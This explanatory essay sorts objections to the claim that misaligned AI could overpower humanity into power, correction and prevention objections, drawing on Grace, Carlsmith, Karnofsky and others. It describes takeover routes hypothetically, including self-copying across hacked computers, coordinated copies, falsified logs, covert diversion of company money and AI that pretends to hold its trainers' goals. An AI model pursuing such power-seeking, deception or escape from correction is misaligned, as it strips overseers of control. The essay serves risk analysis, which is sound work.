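# Objections to the claim that AI could overpower humanity: too little power, or correction in time?

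## The claim that AI could overpower humanity, and three ways to deny it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or some comparably permanent loss. This could happen through misuse, such as a terrorist group using a powerful system for mass killing. It could also happen through misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system need not be hostile to anyone. Suppose a company trains an AI to raise revenue, and everyone there assumes it will do so without wrecking society. If the training instils the goal but not that limit, the AI might earn the company money for years, until it has enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that plainly harm everyone else.

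An AI system with bad goals is an existential danger only if it can achieve them. The overpowering claim is that AI systems with bad goals, in the numbers likely to exist, could take control of the future from humans. Skeptics deny this for different reasons. Some hold that AI will lack the power, while others expect people to notice the bad behaviour and deal with it long before it matters. These objections are easy to confuse, but evidence against one may not weaken the other.

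### The basic case in three claims

At AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the argument around this premise in order to look for holes in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) By "superhuman" she means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Her reconstruction has three claims:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
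2. If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems aim for will probably be about as bad for humans as a universe with nothing in it.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from humans.

The argument for the first claim is mostly economic. A system that can pursue an objective by itself is worth more than one that needs a person to decide each step. Training might also produce goal-directed systems by accident. The argument for the second claim is that nobody has a usable description of human goals or a reliable procedure for giving an AI any particular goal, and a great many possible goals would give a system some reason to gather resources and control.

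The third is the overpowering claim, and Grace gives two routes to it. On the rapid route, superhuman AI destroys humanity quickly. It might already be good enough at technology and strategy to do so, or become good enough through an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which AI improves AI. Alternatively, minds only slightly better than ours might be able to find some very destructive ideas. On the gradual route, AI systems accumulate money, positions and influence more easily than humans do, because they are more intelligent, and over time they come to control the future. Either route is enough, so a skeptic has to block both. Even well-founded doubts about an intelligence explosion weaken only the rapid route.

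People still argue in this form. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. On the pessimistic side, 14 chains from 12 speakers start with misaligned superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and end with the elimination of humanity.

None of the three claims covers what humans do in the meantime. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, Grace, Young and Hart (2024) make this omission an explicit assumption, called "Inaction", that nobody takes any further special action to reduce the risk. They assume inaction rather than predict it, because they want the argument to inform decisions about whether to act. This is a sensible way to show what is at stake, but if the conclusion is read as a forecast, it covers only a world in which people do nothing special about the danger. The four-line version in AI Impacts'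 *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* also goes from competent systems with bad goals to AI control of the future without mentioning any attempt to stop them. Some recent treatments do include the human response. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), for example, lists weak safeguards as a separate condition for catastrophe.

Grace's parallel with corporations shows how much the omission matters. If "corporation" replaces "AI system" throughout, the three claims seem to predict that large companies will destroy the world, which nobody expects. She lists some possible explanations: corporations consist of humans, so people can rein them in to a degree; they are not smart enough; their goals are not coherent enough. Anyone who accepts one of these explanations for companies should ask whether it also holds for AI, and the answer may differ for each explanation.

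### What correction means

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers the human response separately. Joseph Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six premises. The fourth is that some AI systems already in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth in total. The fifth is that some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Even after the damage in the fourth premise, people could prevent the fifth through what Carlsmith calls "correction", which means noticing that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways and keeping it from gaining or holding that power.

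The definition is about power and does not require anyone to fix the system's goals. A lab that switches a system off has corrected it in this sense, even if its staff never learn what the system's goals were or how to train the next one better.

Carlsmith gives an easy case and a hard one. In the easy case, a lab notices that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. Noticing the problem is nearly enough here, because the lab runs the machine and can stop it. In the hard case, an AI has hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them. Everybody may know about the copies and still be unable to end the problem, since any copy they miss can start it again. Carlsmith mentions shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers as the sort of reset people might then have to consider.

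Even when people know where the system is and can reach the switch, stopping it may do serious harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues for an international obligation to regulate AI, describes AI built into power grids, communication networks and the financial system, where a shutdown could disrupt civilization. Correction therefore depends on people being alert, able to reach the system, and willing to accept the consequences of stopping it.

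### Two questions for sorting objections

Three kinds of objection will recur, and each needs a fixed name.

- A **power objection** is a reason to think AI could not overpower humanity even if nobody noticed or repaired its bad goals.
- A **correction objection** is a reason to think people will notice misaligned AI and stop or repair it before it can overpower them.
- A **prevention objection** is a reason to think AI will not have dangerous goals in the first place, so that nothing needs correcting.

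Strictly speaking, a prevention objection doesn't deny that AI could overpower humanity. The claim is about what AI systems with bad goals could do, so someone who expects no such systems to exist can accept it without worrying.

Two questions sort most objections. The first is whether the objection would still give a reason to expect safety if nobody ever noticed or repaired the AI's bad goals. If it would, it is a power objection. The second is whether the objection would still give a reason to expect safety if AI had the ability to overpower humanity. If it would, it is a correction or a prevention objection. A correction objection starts with a misaligned AI and ends with people stopping it, while a prevention objection involves no misaligned AI at all.

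In the Bitcoin wallet example, suppose the AI wants money for its own purposes. A skeptic might reply in four ways.

| Reply to the wallet story | A reason for safety if nobody notices? | A reason for safety if AI could overpower humanity? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty wallet buys nothing, and the AI has no good way to fill it | Yes | No | Power |
| The lab reads its logs and shuts the system down | No | Yes | Correction |
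| Training left the AI with no interest in money of its own | No | Yes | Prevention |
| Turning money into power takes factories, which are hard to get and hard to hide | Yes | Yes | Power and correction |

An AI's lack of money protects people even when nobody at the lab is watching. It doesn't help if the AI has the means to overpower humanity, because by then the AI has found money or can do without it. Logs protect people only if someone reads them. But reading them can help even against a very capable AI, because if the AI needs, say, a month's head start to win, people may stop it before the month is up. The reply about training gets a "no" in the first column because question one assumes that bad goals exist, and this reply denies that.

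The point that an AI would need factories contains two objections. Carlsmith observes that activities such as manufacturing and technological development can require substantial infrastructure, which is noticeable because of its scale. The first objection is that having to build this infrastructure holds an AI back, whether or not anyone is watching. The second is that people could see the infrastructure and intervene, which helps only if someone looks and then acts. Showing that an AI could hide its factories answers only the second objection.

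A "yes" in the table means only that the reply still gives some reason, which may be weak. An AI able to overpower humanity might well be able to falsify the logs, for example. How much growing ability undermines correction is an empirical question that sorting the replies can't answer.

Some familiar objections belong under a different question than they first seem to. "Humans have the armies, the money and the off switch" depends largely on humans noticing the danger, although it sounds like a point about power. Armies do not move against a danger that nobody has noticed, so most of the reassurance disappears under question one. The only barriers left are those that work without suspicion, such as a password the AI does not have or a bank that refuses an account to any customer without a passport. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020)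 identifies a class of AI systems that would lead humanity to extinction even though humanity had the power to prevent it at every point along the way.

Under the overpowering claim, Grace also lists the objection that taking over the universe would be an absurd amount of effort for nearly any human goal, and that the same may be true of most AI goals. An AI trying to raise Amazon's market share might sell people far too much without ever finding murder the best strategy. This looks like a prevention objection, since the AI never tries to take over. But it assumes that takeover would take AI a lot of effort, and as Grace says, it could take an AI much less effort than a person. The objection therefore depends on a power objection, and it weakens as AI becomes more capable.

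An argument can fail both questions and still have a point. One example is "AI will gain power slowly, so people will have time to stop it". Slow growth only delays the problem if nobody notices it, and it no longer helps if AI can already overpower humanity. The argument needs both slow growth and human action, so defending only one of them does not establish it. Other arguments fail both questions because they are about something else. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI does today. The paper finds no empirical support for the charge, but even if it were true, it would concern where attention should go and would not make AI less able to overpower humanity. The paper's "checkpoints for intervention" argument, that humanity will have several distinct chances to head off the threat, is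 clearly a correction objection.

Recent work has made prevention objections more exact. People usually call an AI misaligned when its goals or behaviour are unintended or undesirable, a definition that includes a chatbot that flatters its users. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that an argument for catastrophe needs much more than misalignment in this sense. One possibility is "catastrophic underweighting", where AI systems count some forms of human disempowerment as far less bad than they should. Another is "rapid swamping", where a system values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of disempowering people. A skeptic can accept that companies will release many misaligned AI systems and still doubt that they will be misaligned in either of these ways. Grace raises a similar doubt by comparing AI to image generators, which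 learned what human faces look like and rarely leave out the nose. AI may learn human values about as accurately. She allows for one serious exception, a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the goals its trainers want.

### Why the kinds matter when they are added up

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) give a similar classification of four ways humanity might survive. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, which is a power objection. "Alignment", where the goals of powerful AI keep it from destroying humanity, is prevention. "Oversight", where people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity, is correction. The fourth, a "cultural plateau", is a ban on research into extremely powerful AI. It is partly a power objection, because a ban that holds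 keeps AI weak, but it also depends on people acting in time, because they have to see the danger before they will pass and enforce a ban.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as layers of safety, any one of which is enough. To estimate the risk, they suppose that the earlier layers have failed and ask how likely the next one is to hold. Applied to the three kinds of objection, the method gives

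P(disaster) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

where A is the event that no limit on power holds, B that prevention fails, and C that correction fails. Take an even chance of failure at each step, purely for illustration. If the failures are independent, all three occur one time in eight. If whatever defeats one layer defeats the others too, the figure is one in two. The sorting guards against a simple mistake here. Somebody may have five objections to the overpowering claim, all of which turn out to rest on people noticing trouble in time. That is one layer of safety under five descriptions, and a single piece of bad news about noticing would weaken all of them.

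### Ceilings and delays

Power objections also differ in how long they are meant to hold. The takeover threshold is the level of total AI capability at which AI systems could overpower humans who have the best tools of the day. Nobody knows where this threshold is. According to Grace, AI systems that together are slightly more capable than the exceptionally gifted mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems that together are as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could.

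A ceiling claim is that AI will never reach this threshold. A delay claim is that AI will reach it later, or more slowly, than worried people fear. If a ceiling claim were true, no amount of misaligned AI could overpower humanity, even if no one noticed it.

Ceiling claims are hard to defend. Even if no single machine ever becomes vastly cleverer than a person, Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AI systems of roughly human ability might run large parts of the economy and the weapons. Finding an obstacle in present methods is not enough to establish a ceiling either. Some people argue that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human text to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues, who are asking about survival over thousands of years, reply that such points may bear more on the next few decades than on the millennia. These obstacles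 are offered as ceilings but support only a delay. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, rejects the popular claim that AI progress will stop at human-level capabilities.

A delay claim offers a different kind of reassurance, because if nobody notices or repairs anything, a delay keeps people safe only until AI reaches the takeover threshold. Grace's sketches of possible futures include one in which people waste the delay and one in which they use it. In the first, somewhat superhuman AI systems gain power slowly because they lack rights, information and positions, and the proceeds of their work go to human owners. She adds that they might still take power in the long run if nothing else about the situation changes. In the second, AI starts out doing a minuscule share of the world's thinking and takes several decades to reach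 most of it. By then humanity has long experience of dealing with AI's grabs for power. The delay helps in the second sketch because people learn during it, which makes the delay claim part of a correction objection.

Arguments on the worried side of the debate can have the same gap. One commenter on *The Problem* complained that the essay leaves out important steps because it relies on an unstated assumption of very rapid progress. The commenter wrote that this complaint would hold even if two years with roughly human-level AI were very unlikely to be enough to solve the problem. What people could do with those two years is a separate question from whether they will have them, and it needs its own argument.

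Some delays do not even give people more time to correct AI. Suppose the first unmistakable misbehaviour comes in year 10, AI reaches the takeover threshold in year 12, and a repair begun when the misbehaviour appears takes five years. If the whole sequence happens a decade later, people still have only two years, from year 20 to year 22. A longer interval between the misbehaviour and the threshold would help. With six years, people could finish the repair if they began it within the first year.

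## Limited headroom: whether AI can become much more capable than humans

The tasks themselves may be one limit on how far AI can surpass humans. No machine will ever play tic-tac-toe better than a careful adult, because a careful adult never loses. Headroom is how far performance at a task can rise above the human level before it reaches a limit. If the tasks that matter for taking control of the world have little headroom, an AI could be extraordinarily intelligent and still do them only slightly better than people. Grace, who lists this objection, guesses that there is a lot of headroom but thinks the question is open.

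### Which tasks have room

Grace gives three reasons why a task may have little headroom. First, people may already know what the best performance looks like and come close to it, as they do in tic-tac-toe. Second, they may already have most of the value. Grace estimates that forks are 95% as good as forks can be, so even a brilliant designer could improve them very little. Third, better performance may quickly become intractable. For some problems, every possible method needs a large amount of computation. In chaotic systems, tiny measurement errors grow until forecasts become useless. Grace doubts, for example, that AI can predict the weather much further ahead than humans can.

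Grace expects plenty of room for improvement elsewhere. Winning a contest depends on being better than the opponent, so extra skill stays useful for as long as the opponent keeps competing. Extra speed is useful where thinking is the slow step and a job done twice as fast is worth twice as much. In some games, perhaps including chess, it might be possible to show in theory that perfect play is far better than anything yet seen. People also do some things by very roundabout methods, as when Grace uses her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics. Before anyone built a calculator, one could have guessed that it would outdo people at arithmetic, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads.

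Contests matter most for the overpowering claim, because taking control from people who resist is a contest. Grace points out that contests can have little headroom in another sense. If AI prosecutors and AI defence lawyers are both brilliant, verdicts may come out much as before. But that holds only while both sides have such lawyers. An AI seeking control would only have to win, not create anything of value, and a small edge may be enough. One reader of Grace's essay replied that an AI only slightly better at business could outcompete most people almost at once, and that a slightly better military tactic can defeat a nation.

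Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that the case for worry does not depend on headroom in most tasks, so examples of tasks without it do not change their view. They think two conditions are enough: some valuable tasks have headroom, which gives companies a reason to keep building stronger systems, and AI gets better at taking over the world than people get at preventing it. Competition helps meet the first condition by making goals harder. For example, once one political party has an AI that is superb at placing election advertisements, the other party needs an AI that can beat it.

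Their first condition is easy to accept. The second is disputed, and they say only that it seems very clear to them and that most of their readers will probably agree.

*The Problem* gives a reason to doubt that AI would stop near the level of the best human scientists. The birth canal limits the size of human brains, and improving an AI, though perhaps not trivial, is easier than widening the birth canal. According to the essay, weaker AI systems are likely to have an odd mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong ones are likely to fall well outside the human range.

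### Matrix multiplication: some room, then a limit

For matrix multiplication, results from 2026 give exact figures for both the room for improvement and its limit. Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is one of the basic operations in training and running AI. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices computes n² entries, each a sum of n products, so it takes about n³ multiplications. Researchers want to know how small that exponent can get. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), people thought for centuries that it couldn't go below 3. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes at least eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven.

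Strassen's method saves one multiplication in eight, and the saving compounds for large matrices. A large matrix can be treated as a two-by-two matrix whose entries are blocks. Multiplying two such matrices then takes seven products of blocks, and the method applies again within each product. Each doubling of n therefore multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, which gives an exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Over the following decades, researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.371.

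In August 2026 the prospects for lowering the matrix multiplication exponent much further looked poor. *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, gave 2 as the conjectured answer but noted that even broad generalizations of the technique behind recent records could not get below about 2.308. Then in October OpenAI published a proof, found by an unnamed internal AI model, that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. That proof dealt with complex numbers. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that a separate proof covered every field, meaning any number system with the usual rules of arithmetic. The known barrier applied only to a family of methods, and anyone who had treated it as a limit on the task itself in August would have been proved wrong two months later.

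On November 24 OpenAI published a second paper by an internal model. It proves that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions aren't counted, so the exponent can be no lower than 9/4. The Russian technology site iXBT explains the result in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026).

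The proof works by contradiction and uses a problem that seems unrelated to matrices, checking that a list contains no repeated item. One way to do this is to sort the list and compare neighbours. The proof assumes a multiplication method with an exponent below 9/4 and uses it to compress many such checking networks, each for its own separate list, into one. The compressed network would be smaller than any network for that job can be, so the fast method cannot exist. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The Lean version covers circuits without division, while the theorem in the paper allows division too. Kasanmascheff also reports a competing claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2, which is incompatible with OpenAI's proof.

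IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) explains that, for any power above 9/4, some method keeps the number of operations below a constant times n to that power once n is large enough, while no method does so for any power below 9/4. The table gives rough amounts of work for two matrices with a million rows and columns, leaving out the constant factors.

| Exponent | Origin | Operations at n = 1,000,000 |
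|---|---|---|
| 3 | Textbook method | 10¹⁸ |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2.371 | Best result before October 2026 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2.25 | OpenAI's model, October 2026, optimal by the November proof | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| 2 | Earlier conjecture, ruled out by the November proof | 10¹² |

Human researchers had already made most of the possible improvement, lowering the exponent by about 0.63 out of a maximum of 0.75. AI supplied the last 0.12, which saves a factor of about five at a million rows. The November proof shows that no later system, however intelligent, can lower the exponent further.

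The model went well past people at finding proofs, which is a different task from multiplying matrices. Kasanmascheff reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was most surprised by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2, more than by the figure of 2.25. One step in the proof may matter even more to theorists. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed it while reading the paper. By their analysis, it shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for repeats grows faster than the length of the list. Researchers had been stuck on bounds of this kind since the early 1970s, and OpenAI had not announced that the proof contained one.

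The limit of 9/4 does little to protect people. It describes what happens as matrices become very large, and in practice memory, chip design and constant factors matter too, as IT之家 notes. For four-by-four matrices, the new formula guarantees only that finding the product takes at least 12 multiplications. Strassen's method uses 49, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for complex numbers. A minimum amount of computation for each matrix product also doesn't limit how many products a company can pay for. The discovery doesn't suddenly make AI more powerful, either. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* reports that it will not speed up ChatGPT or similar tools.

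The result is better evidence about research ability. An AI system overtook a whole community of specialists in a field of mathematics, where one good idea can settle a question and a computer can check much of the reasoning. Politics and war offer no such check, so an AI would have to learn partly by acting and waiting to see what other people do. Success in mathematics is therefore only weak evidence that an AI would succeed at taking power.

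### Weather forecasts and long-term plans

Grace's guess about the weather has held up so far. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, write that AI models excel at forecasts up to 15 days ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, in *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), reports signs of improvement in forecasts of average conditions two weeks ahead, with smaller improvement in weeks three and four, which remain very challenging. The useful range is shorter for extreme events, at about 7 to 10 days in tests of the AI model Aurora on cyclones, heatwaves and heavy rain. At two to three weeks, Aurora still had some skill at predicting large-scale circulation patterns, but its forecasts no longer captured the intensity of the extremes.

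AI has brought a much bigger improvement in efficiency, since its forecasts can match those of physics-based models with far less computing. So even when there is little room to forecast further ahead, there can be plenty of room to produce forecasts with less computing.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman extend the weather example to strategy. They expect AI to surpass current human performance in many technical fields, including software engineering and hacking, but doubt that it will have a strong advantage at "three-dimensional chess", their term for elaborate long-term strategies that people cannot follow. Engineers can test a bridge design before construction, but nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

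Their main argument is that intelligence has diminishing returns in forecasting. Over short periods, a sophisticated forecaster does much better than a simple rule of thumb. Uncertainty grows the further ahead both look, until the sophisticated forecaster does no better than the rule and extra intelligence no longer helps. It is also hard to train an AI to carry out long plans. If it receives a reward only at the end of a series of actions, and each action may lead to a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the length of the series. With a 5% risk at each step, the chance is 36% after 20 steps and about 1 in 28,500 after 200.

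Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it, although they earned three times as much as the doctors, and members of parliament scored about 0.7 above it. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But the scores cover only differences between humans, and boards and voters choose leaders for many other reasons. We can infer little from them about an opponent that thinks much faster than any person and can work in thousands of places at once.

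Unpredictability also limits planning more than it limits reacting. A side that cannot foresee next year's crisis may still win if it responds within minutes while its rival takes days. Barak and Edelman's argument does not rule out this advantage in speed. Jenner and Treutlein add that goals spanning only a few years are enough to be dangerous, because they think an AI capable of taking over the world would need less than a year to do it. If they are right, an AI would not need the long plans at which Barak and Edelman expect it to have little advantage. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected more simply that an AI has to find only one deep strategy that works, whereas the skeptic has to rule out all of them.

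### People with AI tools

Barak and Edelman compare AI with humans who have AI help, rather than with unaided humans. They imagine two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They argue that humans would lose control only if AI systems with long-term goals were much stronger than people helped by AI systems with only short-term goals. An AI adviser can explain how a proposed decision will improve revenue or market share, so the human executive can check it. Grace makes a similar point, that humans also become more capable as their tools improve. An AI that makes art is far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who has AI tools.

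People's own tools improve along with AI, which raises the level of capability an AI would need to take over. One reader of Jenner and Treutlein's reply made the point by comparing soldiers. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 men carrying swords, lances and crossbows, and a far smaller modern force could probably have done the same. But no single modern soldier can take over even a small city, because other people have modern weapons too. The reader thought the key question was whether AI systems would collude with one another.

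How long people can keep up this way is uncertain. Grace lists some advantages an AI agent would have over a person with equivalent tools, such as keeping the final goal in view at every step and not having to stop and consult a separate device. She thinks the second advantage matters mostly for brief, fast tasks, and much less for a large decision that takes weeks anyway. Barak and Edelman's essay gives a less encouraging example in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since programs became much stronger, presumably because the human adds nothing.

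The comparison between firms also assumes that the AI engineers and advisers work for the human side. Barak and Edelman say that AI systems built for short-term tasks cannot by design have long-term goals like taking over the world, though they concede in a note that training might produce such goals by accident. If it did, people could be relying on the systems they needed protection from. Their argument about strategy is a power objection, but it depends partly on a prevention objection.

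### One mind and a whole society

Even if the important tasks leave AI plenty of room to outperform humans, Grace doubts that a somewhat superhuman AI would gain much power from being clever. She compares Alice, a stone-age genius, with Bob, who has ordinary intelligence but lives in present-day America. Fetching one pot of water could cost Alice a whole day's work, whereas Bob can have drinks, furniture and electronics shipped to him from overseas. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that people have shared and accumulated over generations, and from a society that coordinates far better. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on.

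On this view, an AI twice as intelligent as any human would get a larger share of the technology everyone else can buy, rather than technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. By Grace's reckoning, someone who expects an AI slightly smarter than a person to invent better weapons by itself is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

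Grace then withdraws much of this reassurance. AI systems can read what humanity has written down, and her best guess is that they will be better than people at extracting what matters from it and at coordinating with one another. Some knowledge exists only in habits or in the layout of a factory, but AI could probably use that too if people gave it the same access they give each other. Whether people will grant that access depends on institutions and trust.

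Grace also allows for an exception that closely fits the matrix result. If several people can solve mathematical problems at difficulty level 9 but nobody can solve one at level 10, then human society as a whole can't solve a level-10 problem either. The first AI to solve one would be only a little better than the best human, but it would surpass all of humanity in that respect. So her argument from accumulated knowledge is much more reassuring about weapons programmes that need huge workforces than about a single decisive idea.

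One commenter on the essay replied more broadly that if groups of humans are powerful because they collaborate, then sooner or later there will be collaborating groups of AIs too. The commenter added that Grace's point stops being very reassuring by the time there is a society of trillions of AI systems.

### How much AI labour there is

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky works out how quickly such a society could appear. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI never becomes much more intelligent than a person and can only do what a capable human working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first one already has enough hardware to run a great many copies.

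In a report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would require. Karnofsky uses her estimates to calculate that if such AI arrives around 2036, the hardware used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over 1,000 times the number of employees at Intel or Google, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the same machines.

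This answers Grace on her own terms. If a single AI falls short of the Manhattan Project by a factor of a hundred thousand, a hundred thousand copies would match the project's headcount, and 300 million copies would match that of 3,000 such projects. The comparison somewhat overstates what the copies could do, since many of the project's workers built and ran industrial plants, which software cannot do without robots or human help. Still, an inability to think much better than humans would not stop AI from overpowering humanity through numbers.

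In the critique *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a self-described non-specialist doubts that the world could absorb hundreds of millions of new workers in about a year. Nobody has managed a workforce that grew so fast, and much of the economy may have little use for so many knowledge workers. But the writer still finds an AI takeover plausible and thinks this conclusion does not depend on such large numbers.

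A more serious gap is that many of the copies might not be working against humanity. Grace says the threat depends on how much of the new thinking is goal-directed, how much of that serves the systems' own goals, and how much of that goes into taking over. These fractions multiply, so if AI does 5% of the world's thinking, a fifth of that is goal-directed, and a tenth of that serves the systems' own goals, then those goals get 0.1% of the world's thinking. Karnofsky sets this question aside by assuming, for the sake of argument, that the systems coordinate to overthrow humanity.

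His assumption may be closer to the truth than the small fractions are, at least for copies of a single model. They come from the same training, so if one has dangerous goals, the others probably do too. The share serving AI's own ends could therefore be almost none or almost all, and an average of one-tenth would describe neither outcome.

### A ceiling or a slow rise

If the tasks needed for a takeover had so little headroom that AI could never reach the takeover threshold, AI's power would have a true ceiling, and the headroom argument would be a power objection. Only this version of the argument works without people intervening, but little of the evidence supports it. Chaos limits foresight, but for the defenders as well. The quantity of AI labour has no obvious ceiling, and Grace accepts that if people keep building hardware, AI will presumably do most of the world's thinking at some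 point.

The case for a slow rise is stronger. Grace points out that a feedback loop in which AI improves AI could run at almost any speed. Existing technology already helps improve technology without causing explosive growth. Barak and Edelman cite evidence that an AI system's performance depends in regular ways on data and computing power. If that strictly limits what better software alone can do, an AI improving itself would have to obtain more hardware, which takes time.

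Grace writes that a long period in which advanced AI does little of the world's thinking would probably prevent immediate death and "improve humanity's prospects for controlling a slow-moving AI power grab". Preventing immediate death requires only that AI is still too weak to cause it, but controlling a power grab depends on people taking action to correct the problem.

The commenter who wrote about trillions of AI systems noticed the same shift. To the commenter, most of Grace's points about power seemed to show that AI able to overpower humanity might come a bit later, rather than never. The commenter guessed that "the real point of all that is to argue for slow takeoff", a gradual rise in AI's abilities, which would imply that doom is unlikely. But the commenter was not confident that a slow takeoff is less risky than a fast one.

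A commenter on *The Problem* gave a more specific reason to expect time to help. If AI systems about as good as humans at software engineering and computer security exist for several years before wildly superhuman AI arrives, the world it arrives in will be very different from today's because it will already have those systems. When a reader of Jenner and Treutlein's reply to Grace suggested that she had been arguing that slow takeoff makes things go fine, one of them agreed that her points support a slow takeoff. For that author, the crux was how much a slow takeoff would help, because most of the reasons to expect trial and error to fail with AI, such as deception, would still apply.

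## Institutional control: whether AI can gain power that people do not grant

Outperforming people at a task does not by itself give anyone control over them. Much of a person's power comes from what others grant, such as a salary, property rights, an office, or cooperation. AI systems start with none of these, so people might stay in control by withholding them, even if the systems outperform people at most tasks and run in millions of copies.

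Grace builds on her point about accumulated knowledge. A modern person's access to what society has built up depends on their place in it, including whether anyone employs, pays or listens to them, and whether they hold citizenship or the presidency. If AI also gains power by dealing with society, its power will depend on what people allow it to do, and they may choose to allow very little. Without legal rights, for example, an AI would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics.

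### How far intelligence gets anyone

The gradual route to an AI takeover depends on greater intelligence eventually making up for a lack of money, allies or standing. Grace knows of no reason to think it will. She imagines two rivals, Charlotte and David. If Charlotte has more control than David today, Grace questions whether that will tend to give her a still larger share later. It is a bolder assumption that Charlotte will come out ahead because she is cleverer, even if David starts with more of everything else. A clever AI without money or rights would be in Charlotte's position in this second case.

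Grace's evidence is mostly about people, though Grace also looks at other species and observes that elephants do not rule gnats. By Grace's very rough figures, someone with an IQ of 130, in about the top 2%, earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than average, which fits the Swedish test scores that Barak and Edelman cite. Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Many people who become very successful through their minds, such as writers and comedians, do so by displaying their cleverness to an audience. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices about the world, less often become extremely rich and famous.

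This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, but weaker evidence about AI. One of Grace's readers replied that studies usually measure IQ only up to 130, while most very high earners, who hold a disproportionate share of wealth, probably score above that. Elephants and gnats are also a convenient comparison, because they hardly compete. Elephants and humans do compete for land, and humans now decide how much elephants get.

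Grace anticipates the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much. She points out that the best and worst chess players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, while an amateur may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points better than someone moving at random. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s and world-champion level only in 1997. So the range of human ability is wide compared with the range below it. But a takeover would depend on abilities above the human range, and on numbers, since an AI could make a hundred thousand copies of itself and a clever person can't.

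### Wages and trust

Grace doubts that AI systems will gain power by earning money. She expects them to sell most of their intellectual work, much as a household sells its labour instead of building up a private economy. The main thing they could gain from this is wages, but they probably won't receive any, because they don't need pay to motivate them and the proceeds will go to the people who presumably own them. She allows for a small exception, in which an AI that writes advertisements might satisfy the client and slightly further its own aims in the same text.

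The leak could be much bigger than that, because a person or a machine can direct money without owning it. A fund manager, for example, invests millions that belong to other people. An AI in charge of a company's purchasing could likewise steer some of the company's money towards its own ends for as long as the owners failed to notice. Sending an AI's wages to the owners limits what it can own, but they would still have to watch closely how it spends their money.

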